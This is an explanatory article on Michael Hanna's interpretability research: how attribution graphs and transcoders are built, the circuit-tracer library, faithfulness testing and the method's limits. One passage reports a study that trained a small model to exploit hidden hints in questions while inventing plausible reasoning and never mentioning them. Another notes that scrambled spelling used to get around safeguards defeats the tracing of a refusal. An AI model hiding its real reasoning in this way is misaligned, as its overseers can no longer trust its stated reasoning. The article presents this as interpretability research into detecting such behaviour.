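# Michael Hanna on what attribution graphs can and cannot reveal

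## Who Michael Hanna is and how an attribution graph is built

Michael Hanna is a doctoral researcher in computational linguistics at the University of Amsterdam and works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the computations inside it. After degrees in computer science, linguistics and cognitive science, Hanna began the doctorate in September 2022 under Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov. Hanna describes the research as a mix of cognitive science and mechanistic interpretability, and much of it has concerned circuits, the sets of model components responsible for a particular behaviour. An early paper with Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien explained how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model, completes a prompt with a number greater than another number in the prompt. In *Fellowship Proposal* (2025), Hanna calls it the first application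 of circuits to mathematics. Later work with Belinkov and Pezzelle located the parts of models behind different linguistic abilities and found possible differences from how the human brain processes language. Hanna went to Berkeley for a fellowship with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from March to September 2025. There Hanna and another fellow, Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote circuit-tracer, an open-source library for making attribution graphs, supervised by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. Hanna expects to finish the doctorate around March 2027.

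An attribution graph is a diagram of a single prediction by a language model. It shows which internal quantities raised or lowered the score of the next word, by how much, and what produced those quantities. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and applied it to Anthropic's models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues described an implementation for models whose weights anyone can download in *circuit-tracer* (2025). Anthropic's announcement of the library, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. The qualifier is needed because of how the graphs are built.

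### From neurons to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token position by a long vector of numbers. In each of the model's layers, attention moves information between positions, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both add their output to the position's running vector, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the last position's vector with a stored vector for each item in its vocabulary to get a logit, the raw score for that item as the next token. Since every part adds to the same stream, researchers can in principle split a logit into contributions from earlier parts.

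The neurons inside the MLPs are poor units for such a split, although they are the natural choice. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. This is probably because a model has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Neuron activations are also rarely exactly zero, so nearly every neuron contributes something on any given prompt, and it is hard to tell when one is meaningfully active.

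Transcoders are a way around both problems. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), developed them for circuit analysis. A transcoder is an auxiliary model that predicts an MLP's output from its input in two stages, encoding and decoding:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

h̃′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the vector that enters the MLP, h̃′ is the transcoder's estimate of the vector h′ that comes out, and z is a much longer list of numbers between the two. The function f keeps the entries of z from going negative; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b. Each entry of z is a feature. A feature's encoder vector, one row of W_enc, determines how strongly it activates on a given input. The feature then adds its decoder vector, one column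 of W_dec, to the output in proportion to its activation.

During training the language model itself stays unchanged. The transcoder sees up to billions of tokens' worth of MLP inputs and outputs, and training minimises a sum of two terms:

‖h′ − h̃′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises the total activation of the features, so that most of them stay at zero on any given input. The constant λ sets the trade-off between the two. Some versions of f allow only a fixed number of active features and need no second term. Researchers make z far longer than h, often 32 times as long or more, so that different concepts can have separate features. The transcoders that Hanna and colleagues trained for Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, have 163,840 features per layer.

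Neither term measures whether a feature stands for a single concept. Researchers hope that sparsity and width will produce such features, but they have to check by looking. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder, an older kind of auxiliary model, and judged each without knowing its origin. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, so the two were about equally readable. The transcoder's advantage is that it stands in for an MLP's computation, replacing a tangle of neurons with a short list of active features. A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the vector it received, so an effect that runs from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it still has to pass through the neurons.

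### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder also takes its input at one layer, but its features contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. The prediction for the MLP at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers so far, where z(k) stands for the features at layer k and W_dec(k→ℓ) for the decoder that carries them to layer ℓ:

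ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) z(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) z(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) z(ℓ)

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations than per-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features, each passing the same signal to the next layer. Cross-layer transcoders collapsed this path into features at layer 1. This makes a graph easier to read, but it can also hide real interactions between features. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across layers, and the cross-layer graph did not show this.

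Cross-layer transcoders also take more compute to train and more space to store, since each feature needs a separate decoder for every later layer. Stepan Shabalin, Mateusz Piotrowski, Curt Tigges and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 in their section of a joint 2025 post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better, even with the number of parameters matched, but per-layer ones were not dramatically worse. circuit-tracer started with per-layer transcoders and later added support for cross-layer ones. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used per-layer transcoders throughout *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

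### The local replacement model

The algorithm first replaces every MLP in the model with its transcoder. This replacement alone is too inaccurate, because small errors at one layer feed into the next and grow. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but without high confidence. With their largest cross-layer transcoder, the top prediction matched the original model's only about half the time.

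The second step removes the mismatch for one prompt at a time. The researcher runs the original model on the prompt, records each MLP's output at each position, subtracts the transcoder's estimate, and adds the difference back as a constant. With these error terms, the modified network gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, because the constants would be wrong for any other. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by its tangent, which matches the curve at one point but may diverge as soon as one moves away from it.

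Each error term becomes an error node in the graph. An error node can have outgoing edges, since the missing part of an MLP's output affects later features and logits. It has no incoming edges, and nobody can label it, because it is whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. If a large share of the nodes are error nodes, the explanation can be incomplete.

The third step freezes two quantities at the values they took when the original model ran on the prompt. One is the denominators in layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. The other is the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each position draws from each earlier one. Both depend nonlinearly on the model's activations. With both held constant, the only nonlinearity left is the function f inside each feature, so everything between one feature's output and the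 next feature's input is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

Freezing an attention pattern fixes only where a head draws information from. The head still transforms and moves that information, so an edge can start at one token position and end at another. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a made-up acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features on the word "Digital" influence, through attention heads, features at the end of the prompt that promote a D in the right place. The word "National" has hardly any effect in the same graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly contributes to the attention patterns, which the method takes as given and does not explain.

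### Computing the edges

With the nonlinearities out of the way, the direct effect of a source s on a target t has a simple form:

A(s→t) = z_s × w(s→t)

The first factor is the source feature's activation on this prompt, and the second is a fixed weight. For per-layer transcoders, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this weight as the product of the decoder vector of s, the frozen network between the two features, and the encoder vector of t. An input token or error node has no activation to multiply by, and its own vector replaces the decoder vector. "Direct" means that the effect passes through no other feature. Influence that passes through other features appears as a path of several edges.

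The algorithm computes these numbers efficiently with a backward pass, which training also uses to measure how sensitive a network's output is to each of its parts. The pass starts with the target's encoder vector at the point where the target takes its input, and runs backwards through the frozen network. Multiplying the result by each earlier node's output gives the edge from that node to the target, so one pass yields every edge into one target. For a logit, the starting vector is the stored vector of that vocabulary item minus the average over the whole vocabulary. The algorithm repeats the pass for each target. Hanna and Ameisen started from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, and limited the search to the 7,500 most influential features. Building a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for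 the one with 14 billion parameters.

Earlier methods for finding feature circuits either switched off each active feature in turn and reran the model, which is slow, or estimated the effects from gradients, which is faster but less accurate. In an attribution graph, the edges are exact, given the frozen quantities. Apart from constant offsets, the edges into a feature add up to its input before f applies.

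### A toy graph

A five-node graph can show the arithmetic. Suppose there are no offsets, the only paths are the four in the table, feature F uses ReLU, and F's output direction adds 1.5 to the logit for each unit of F's activation.

| From | To | Calculation | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input token | Feature F | fixed contribution | 3 |
| First error node | Feature F | fixed contribution | 1 |
| Feature F | Logit | 4 × 1.5 | 6 |
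| Second error node | Logit | fixed contribution | 2 |

The two edges into F sum to 4, and since ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, F's activation is 4. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives the edge of 6 from F to the logit. The second error node adds 2, so the logit is 8, the score the original model gives on this prompt. The token has no direct edge to the logit and influences it only through F. The only explanation for one unit of F's activation and two units of the logit is that the transcoder missed something.

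### From the full graph to a labelled circuit

Real graphs are far larger. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the algorithm prunes them. It first takes the absolute value of each edge's weight and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. It then multiplies these shares along every path from a node to the logits and adds up the results to get that node's total influence, direct and indirect. By default, it keeps the smallest set of nodes that together hold 80% of the influence, then the edges that hold 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. One of their acronym graphs had 236 nodes at a 95% node threshold and 55 at the default 80%.

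Researchers label the surviving features mostly by hand. For each feature, they look at the texts on which it is most active and the vocabulary items that its decoder vector most promotes or suppresses, then write a short description. They then merge features that play the same role on the prompt into a supernode. In the "DAG" example, they merge three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because all that matters on this prompt is that the word starts with D. Researchers usually publish the resulting feature circuit, a small labelled part of the full graph, as their explanation.

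This stage requires judgement, and people make mistakes. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented "the sum ends in 5", when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could catch the error because arithmetic let them test the feature on every possible case, which few other subjects allow. They also tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. Others have since used language models as annotators. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses 15 human-labelled graphs from a circuit-tracer demonstration as reference examples, on prompts as simple as "3 + 5 =" and "The keys on the cabinet".

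A finished circuit still describes the local replacement model, and the original may work differently. Researchers therefore test it with interventions, changing a feature's value inside the original model and observing the effect on later features and the output. In the toy graph, setting F to zero should lower the logit from 8 to 2. Ameisen and colleagues point out that testing a single edge this way is almost certain to succeed when attention patterns stay frozen, because the edge is already a fixed linear effect. Tests of longer chains are more informative. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A should also weaken C. Over 20 prompts on the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching the first feature off.

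## 2025: the case for feature circuits and for open tools

Hanna wrote the fellowship proposal before circuit-tracer came out, and Google awarded the fellowship in October 2025, according to Hanna's announcement. Hanna begins the proposal by conceding that mechanistic interpretability has had only a modest impact so far. One reason is that many methods produce "interpretability illusions", explanations that look correct but do not match what happens inside the model.

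In *Introduction to Interpretability in NLP*, a university lecture, Hanna describes a case of this. Researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read from the internal vectors of BERT, an older Google language model, whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In a sentence like "The lawyers questioned the judge", a probe could tell that "lawyers" was plural even from the vector for "judge". Hanna and two colleagues altered the vectors and watched BERT's predictions to test whether it uses this information when it picks a verb form. BERT relied on the information where a linguist would expect it to, but did not use the copy stored at "judge".

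Such interventions can show that an internal mechanism causes a behaviour, which a probe cannot do. But Hanna argues that they lack a common procedure, whereas probing works in much the same way whatever the question. The right intervention may be different each time, and this has kept people outside the field from adopting causal methods.

The general method for finding circuits requires a model, a task and a way to score performance. A researcher finds the attention heads and MLPs responsible for the task, then disables everything else to check that they suffice. Hanna had also applied this method to gender bias and to how mechanisms change during training. It produces a component circuit, which shows which parts of the model perform a task, but not what each part represents. In the lecture, Hanna uses the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small to warn students about this limitation. The researchers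 had tested the circuit's structure, but not their account of what each part was doing, which relied a good deal on intuition.

Feature circuits could supply the missing meanings. Hanna's example in the proposal comes from work with Aaron Mueller on the fragment "After the politician signed the bill". A comma should follow if "bill" is the object of "signed", but "was" might follow if "bill" is the subject of a new clause. The circuit contains features for object nouns that promote the comma and features for subject nouns that promote "was", so it shows both readings competing. Hanna expected such circuits to answer questions that were hard to answer with earlier techniques, such as whether models plan and how they produce chains of thought that misrepresent how they reached an answer.

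Researchers have since worked on both questions. Hanna and Ameisen studied planning. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing plausible reasoning. It scored 98% with hints and 38% without, and never mentioned the hints. They then used public cross-layer transcoders, trained on the original model, to look for anomalies in the retrained model.

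The proposal is more confident about features than the evidence allowed. Hanna writes that features "represent single model concepts", although a later passage adds "ideally". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper with Hanna among its 23 authors, had found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons at isolating concepts that the researchers had specified in advance. This finding means that a feature's label needs testing, but it does not refute the case for feature circuits, since a model may not use the concepts that researchers choose.

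### The faithfulness test and why it fits poorly

The standard test of a component circuit measures its faithfulness. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, set it up with pairs of prompts. "The keys on the cabinet" calls for a verb like "are", and the corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", calls for "is". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, but on every connection outside the circuit substitutes the signal from a run on the second. If the circuit is faithful, the model should still prefer "are". To compare tasks, they rescale the result:

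faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the task score with only the circuit intact, b is the whole model's score on the original prompts, and b′ is its score on the corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the whole model does on corrupted prompts.

Hanna and colleagues showed that overlap between circuits can mislead. Others had often judged circuit-finding methods by how much their circuits overlapped with ones people had found by hand. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, a popular fast method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. The method had underrated the connection from the input to the first MLP, without which little else works. Across tasks, the circuit for naming a country's capital had a node overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for naming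 a thing's category, as in "diamonds, and other" followed by "gems". The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

A circuit can be faithful, reproducing the model's performance, and still miss important components, including ones that work against the right answer. In the same paper, the researchers use the term completeness for the absence of such omissions. Testing for it is resource-intensive, and they had no satisfactory way to do it.

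The 2025 benchmark was meant to replace each paper's own metrics with common ones, on four tasks and five models. Hanna's circuit-finding library is the basis of its circuit track. Since faithfulness depends on circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure it at many sizes. One score is the area under the resulting curve. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which also penalises circuits that outperform the model by leaving out components that hurt performance. For one model, they know the true circuit and can compare against it directly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) covers a competition built on the benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well.

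The nodes in that circuit track are mostly whole attention heads and MLPs, and Hanna argues in the proposal that the test works poorly for feature circuits. Each head or MLP carries many features, so a component circuit keeps much of the model's routine processing along with the part under study. A readable feature circuit may keep only a few dozen features. Even if these can matter a great deal to the prediction, the behaviour may still collapse when everything else is removed.

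Samuel Marks and colleagues, who developed feature circuits built from sparse autoencoders, ran into this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that the circuits they interpret have a faithfulness of only 0.21 and that removing the error nodes severely disrupts the model. Hanna would attribute much of such a low score to the test. The review concludes that the interpretable part of the circuit depends on a remainder that nobody has interpreted. Both explanations can be true, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

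*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps the older test, measuring faithfulness and completeness at a range of circuit sizes. But it includes a sparse autoencoder's error term (the remainder its features don't capture) in the circuit if the term is influential enough, so a high score no longer means that the readable features account for the behaviour.

The usual alternative, which Hanna and Mueller also used, is to intervene on each feature in the circuit and check that the output changes as the feature's label implies. Hanna accepts this as validation but calls it "non-standardized" and "ad-hoc". This method also cannot detect a missing feature, since it only tests features the researcher has already found.

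### The proposed benchmark

Hanna proposed a benchmark in three parts:

1. Train toy models to solve a task with a known feature circuit, and check whether a method recovers it.
2. In small real models, switch off every feature in turn, record the true effect on the output or on other features, and compare this with the effect that a method estimates.
3. For a standard set of tasks in real models, intervene on the features of a proposed circuit and check whether the model's behaviour changes as their labels suggest.

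As of December 2026, Hanna does not appear to have released this benchmark, though other researchers' work corresponds to parts of it.

The first part has the clearest precedent. InterpBench, which Hanna cites as the model for it, starts with short programs written in a language whose operations resemble a transformer's, the architecture behind current language models. A compiler turns each program into a transformer, and further training makes the weights more realistic while preserving the computation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends this collection because there is still no established way to find a provably correct circuit in a real model. However, the circuits in this collection are component circuits.

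Toy models have mostly exposed failures in transcoders. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread studied a network that computes absolute values with two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative. They showed that a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the network's even when its output matches. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model of Boolean logic. The model computed its answer in several steps, but the transcoder could represent the computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. An intervention on the output alone might not reveal the difference, which is a good reason to want the first part of Hanna's benchmark.

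*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) comes closest to providing the second part. Li switched off individual features in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and compared the true change in the next layer's features with the change that an attribution graph predicts. The median error was 0.739, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change. The autoencoders keep only the 16 highest-scoring features at each position, so a small change can replace one selected feature with another, but the graph assumes that the selection stays the same. Recomputing the selection cut the error to 0.121.

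But the corrected predictions were worse at estimating how the model's preference between verb forms would change. A benchmark could therefore rank two methods differently depending on whether it scores effects on features or on the output, and Hanna's proposal allows either. Li's main result also may not apply to circuit-tracer, because most of its transcoders use ReLU, which has no such cutoff. In the one ReLU pair that Li tested, features switching on or off accounted for about 5% of the squared change, compared with 73% to 84% in the other pairs.

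*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a more encouraging result: edge weights agreed substantially with measured effects across 36,000 interventions, though each intervention changed a feature only slightly and did not switch it off.

Work on the third part has focused mainly on the labels. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses the cross-layer transcoders that Hanna and colleagues released. One language model describes each feature from 40 texts that activate it strongly. A second model writes new examples from the description alone, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature. This can catch a bad label, but testing a whole circuit would still require a set of standard tasks with agreed interventions.

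### circuit-tracer and who can use it

Without a standard benchmark, the main safeguard is for other people to repeat the work. Hanna thought this was difficult because training the auxiliary models is expensive and sensitive to settings that researchers often document badly, and because finding the circuits takes technical skill. The proposal was therefore to provide a library, ready-made transcoders and a website that anyone could use.

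Anthropic released the library on 29 May 2025. It said it did so because understanding of AI lags far behind progress in capabilities, and open tools would let more people study what happens inside models. It also invited outsiders to analyse graphs its own researchers had not yet worked through.

circuit-tracer covers finding a circuit, displaying and labelling it, and intervening on its features. Only one earlier library had covered all three, and it did not let users label circuits interactively. Earlier tools also required a dataset of prompts and a metric, while circuit-tracer needs a single prompt. Hanna and colleagues made it work on models of up to 14 billion parameters, where earlier open work had stopped at 2 billion. Since transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain, the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed.

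The library came with per-layer transcoders for three families of open models: Google's Gemma-2 2B, Meta's Llama-3.2 1B and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It also included cross-layer transcoders for the Gemma and Llama models. Hanna and colleagues trained all of these except the per-layer Gemma set, which came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope project.

Running the library locally requires a graphics card with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. People without one can run Gemma-2 2B on the free tier of Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, requires no code. Two weeks after the release, Lin (2025) wrote in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that users had made almost 5,000 graphs there. Generating a graph takes a few seconds, and its link can include the labels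 and groupings, so a reader can open a published circuit and inspect the features behind each label.

*Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used cross-layer transcoders to re-examine the greater-than task in GPT-2, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied in 2023. It recovered interesting structure, but also found differences from the circuit described in the 2023 work. The differences may come from how transcoders break up a computation, so they do not settle which account is right.

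### The Dallas and Spanish tests

Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the library by repeating two findings Anthropic had made on its own models. The first concerns the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could reach "Austin" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a learned direct association between the two cities. The attribution graph for Gemma-2 2B contained a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests the two-step route. The graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas contained California features.

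They then tried to swap the state. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably the value on the Oakland prompt. They limited the intervention to layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the altered features to take effect. These were the five most likely next tokens before and after:

| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
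|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

The paper is inconsistent on two details. The chart of these results uses a differently worded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", and its caption describes the Texas features as "ablated", which would normally mean set to zero.

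The second test used the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), which Gemma-2 2B continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value at every position except the start-of-text marker, and kept them there while the model generated its continuation, which became "basket for the Boston Celtics". The model switched to English but still named the same sport, as expected if it represents language and sport separately. However, Jordan never played for the Celtics, and the paper shows only one continuation for each condition, so it is hard to know how cleanly the intervention separated language from content.

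These are very large interventions. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative in normal operation, so multiplying it by −4 puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself. Setting the Texas features to zero would test whether the model needs them. A negative value also pushes the model away from Texas, which could change the output even if the features normally contributed little.

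The Dallas test also changed two things at once. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, tried the changes separately on Neuronpedia. Pushing down the Texas features made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and pushing down the features for "capital" made it answer "Texas". Steering with a California feature alone produced "Sacramento", so that answer is little evidence about the role of the Texas features. The Albany result is better evidence that they determine which state's capital the model gives. Lin wrote that such results do not prove the hypothesis but are "still pretty strong evidence".

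That seems about right, because random damage to a model would be unlikely to produce the capital of another state. After the swap, Sacramento was also almost three times as likely as "San", which begins the names of several larger Californian cities, so the model was still predicting a capital, not just any Californian city. But Austin kept about a fifth of its original probability despite the strong intervention. This may be partly due to a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which the test does not rule out. Hanna and colleagues conclude only that the result "suggests" an intermediate representation of the state.

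Interventions of this size cannot confirm the numbers on a graph's edges either. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares predicted and measured effects for sparse autoencoder features. The predictions were close for small changes but broke down for most of the pairs tested when the changes were five times as large. A graph can therefore correctly show which features matter and in which direction, but be far off on how much effect a large intervention will have. A stricter test than either demonstration would use smaller interventions at several strengths and change unrelated features by the same amount for comparison.

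### What open tools do not reach

Attribution needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot use circuit-tracer on closed models such as Claude. Neuronpedia displays the graphs Anthropic made for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Visitors can read those graphs and question the labels, but they cannot trace a new prompt or run an intervention, so they have to trust Anthropic's account of its own results.

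The library needs a transcoder for every MLP in the model as well as open weights. Users can add their own transcoders, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published code for training cross-layer transcoders on modest hardware. But training remains expensive for large models, and the transcoders that Hanna and colleagues released only cover models of up to 14 billion parameters. The free services are even more limited. When Neuronpedia added Qwen-3 4B in August 2025, it did not yet allow interventions on that model and limited prompts to 64 tokens, which ruled out most of the long reasoning that Hanna had hoped feature circuits would explain.

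## After the release: the limits that Hanna and co-authors reported

Several groups had reimplemented attribution graphs by the time Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen assessed the method for the joint 2025 post by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues. The three found that the graphs were generally sensible and reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, though "with some uninterpretable components and missing pieces". Both their section of the post and the circuit-tracer paper of November 2025 describe what the graphs miss.

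### Error nodes and the replacement score

Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" and block them from tracing the important circuits. This is easy to overlook because a local replacement model always gives exactly the same output as the original model on its prompt. The error terms guarantee this match by making up for whatever the transcoders miss. Even if the transcoders had learned nothing and always output zero, the match would be exact, but the error nodes would carry the whole output of every MLP and the graph would not explain any of that output.

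Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the influence on the output traces back to input tokens and not to error nodes. They call this the replacement score. In the toy graph from the first section, feature F gets 3 of its 4 units of input from the token, and the logit gets 6 of its 8 units from F. The score is the product of these shares:

0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625

The other 0.4375 comes from the error nodes. The second one contributes 0.25 directly, and the first contributes 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 through F.

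The completeness score, a less strict measure, is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features, weighted toward nodes with more influence on the output. In the toy graph it is 0.75, because F and the logit each get three quarters of their input from tokens or features. The gap between the two scores grows as paths get longer. With one more feature in the chain and the same share of error at each step, completeness would stay at 0.75 but the replacement score would fall to about 0.42.

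Real graphs show a similar gap. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got completeness scores of 0.80 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.78 with per-layer ones, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, respectively. Per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

Sometimes error nodes hide all of the computation that researchers want to trace. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to write a macro that searches for passwords, using scrambled spelling and capitals in the request. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. This did not surprise them, because the text was unlike most of the transcoder's training data. The weakness matters for safety work because people trying to get around a model's safeguards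 often use unusual text.

One possible remedy is to train the transcoders on the behaviour of the whole network. Stepan Shabalin, Mateusz Piotrowski, Curt Tigges, Jack Merullo and Gonçalo Paulo tried this on GPT-2 in their section of the post by Lindsey and colleagues. They put all the transcoders into the model at once, without error terms, and trained them to bring its predictions closer to the original model's. The KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score worsened, from 0.723 to 0.705, so they did not pursue the idea. They thought that giving more weight to reconstructing each MLP's output might have worked better.

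The two measures can move in opposite directions because KL divergence compares final predictions, while the replacement score depends on how much of the computation runs through error nodes on the way. Transcoders could improve the final predictions by making errors that cancel out before the last layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) groups the replacement score with measures of reconstruction and argues that researchers should also care how well the replacement model works as a whole. Ideally, it would explain the behaviour without error terms and respond to interventions as the original model does. The fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders did better at explaining the behaviour without error terms, even though their graphs scored worse.

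### Why the model attended there

Hanna and colleagues also warn that transcoder circuits often miss features relevant to attention, because the algorithm freezes the attention patterns. A graph therefore cannot show why the model attended to one position rather than another.

Attribution graphs sometimes leave out the step that researchers most want to explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph that Ameisen and colleagues made for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it chose which word to copy. They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

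Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. For each pair of positions, an attention head computes a score that helps determine how much information moves from one, the key position, to the other, the query position. If x_q and x_k are the vectors at the query and key positions, and W_QK is a fixed matrix belonging to the head, then

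score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Sparse autoencoders break each vector into features, a constant offset and an error. The attention score is then the sum of one term for each pair of query and key features, plus terms for the offsets and errors. A researcher can sort the terms by size to see which pairs of features made the head attend to that position. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, since several heads can carry information between the same two positions.

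In the "Aunt Sally" example, they found that the relevant heads responded to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where those heads compute their scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to the option that had "correct answer" features on it.

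The researchers also used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to recall the colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set did so when it did not. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The original graphs could not have shown the heads' separate roles, because they add up the contributions of all the heads.

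These gains come with drawbacks. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues place a sparse autoencoder at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. But an edge can then run through an MLP's neurons, which makes it nonlinear, the problem transcoders were meant to avoid. They tried two alternatives, but errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. Error nodes also stopped them from finding out how the model computed the "correct answer" features. Because positions compete for a head's attention, a full explanation may also need to cover why the head did not attend elsewhere, which still takes manual inspection.

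People outside Anthropic got a related tool in April 2026, when Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on Neuronpedia. The graphs use sparse replacements for the model's attention layers and MLPs that OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, had built. Attention features appear as triangles, and selecting one shows the pairs of features that contribute most to where it attends. A triangle does not necessarily correspond to a single head in the model. In an earlier test on Pythia-160M, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) found that about half of the replacement heads came from one original head and the rest mixed several.

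Another approach is to change the model so there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that made most of GPT-2's attention connections inactive. Accounting for 90% of the attribution in the retrained model took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. But the simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

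### One prompt at a time

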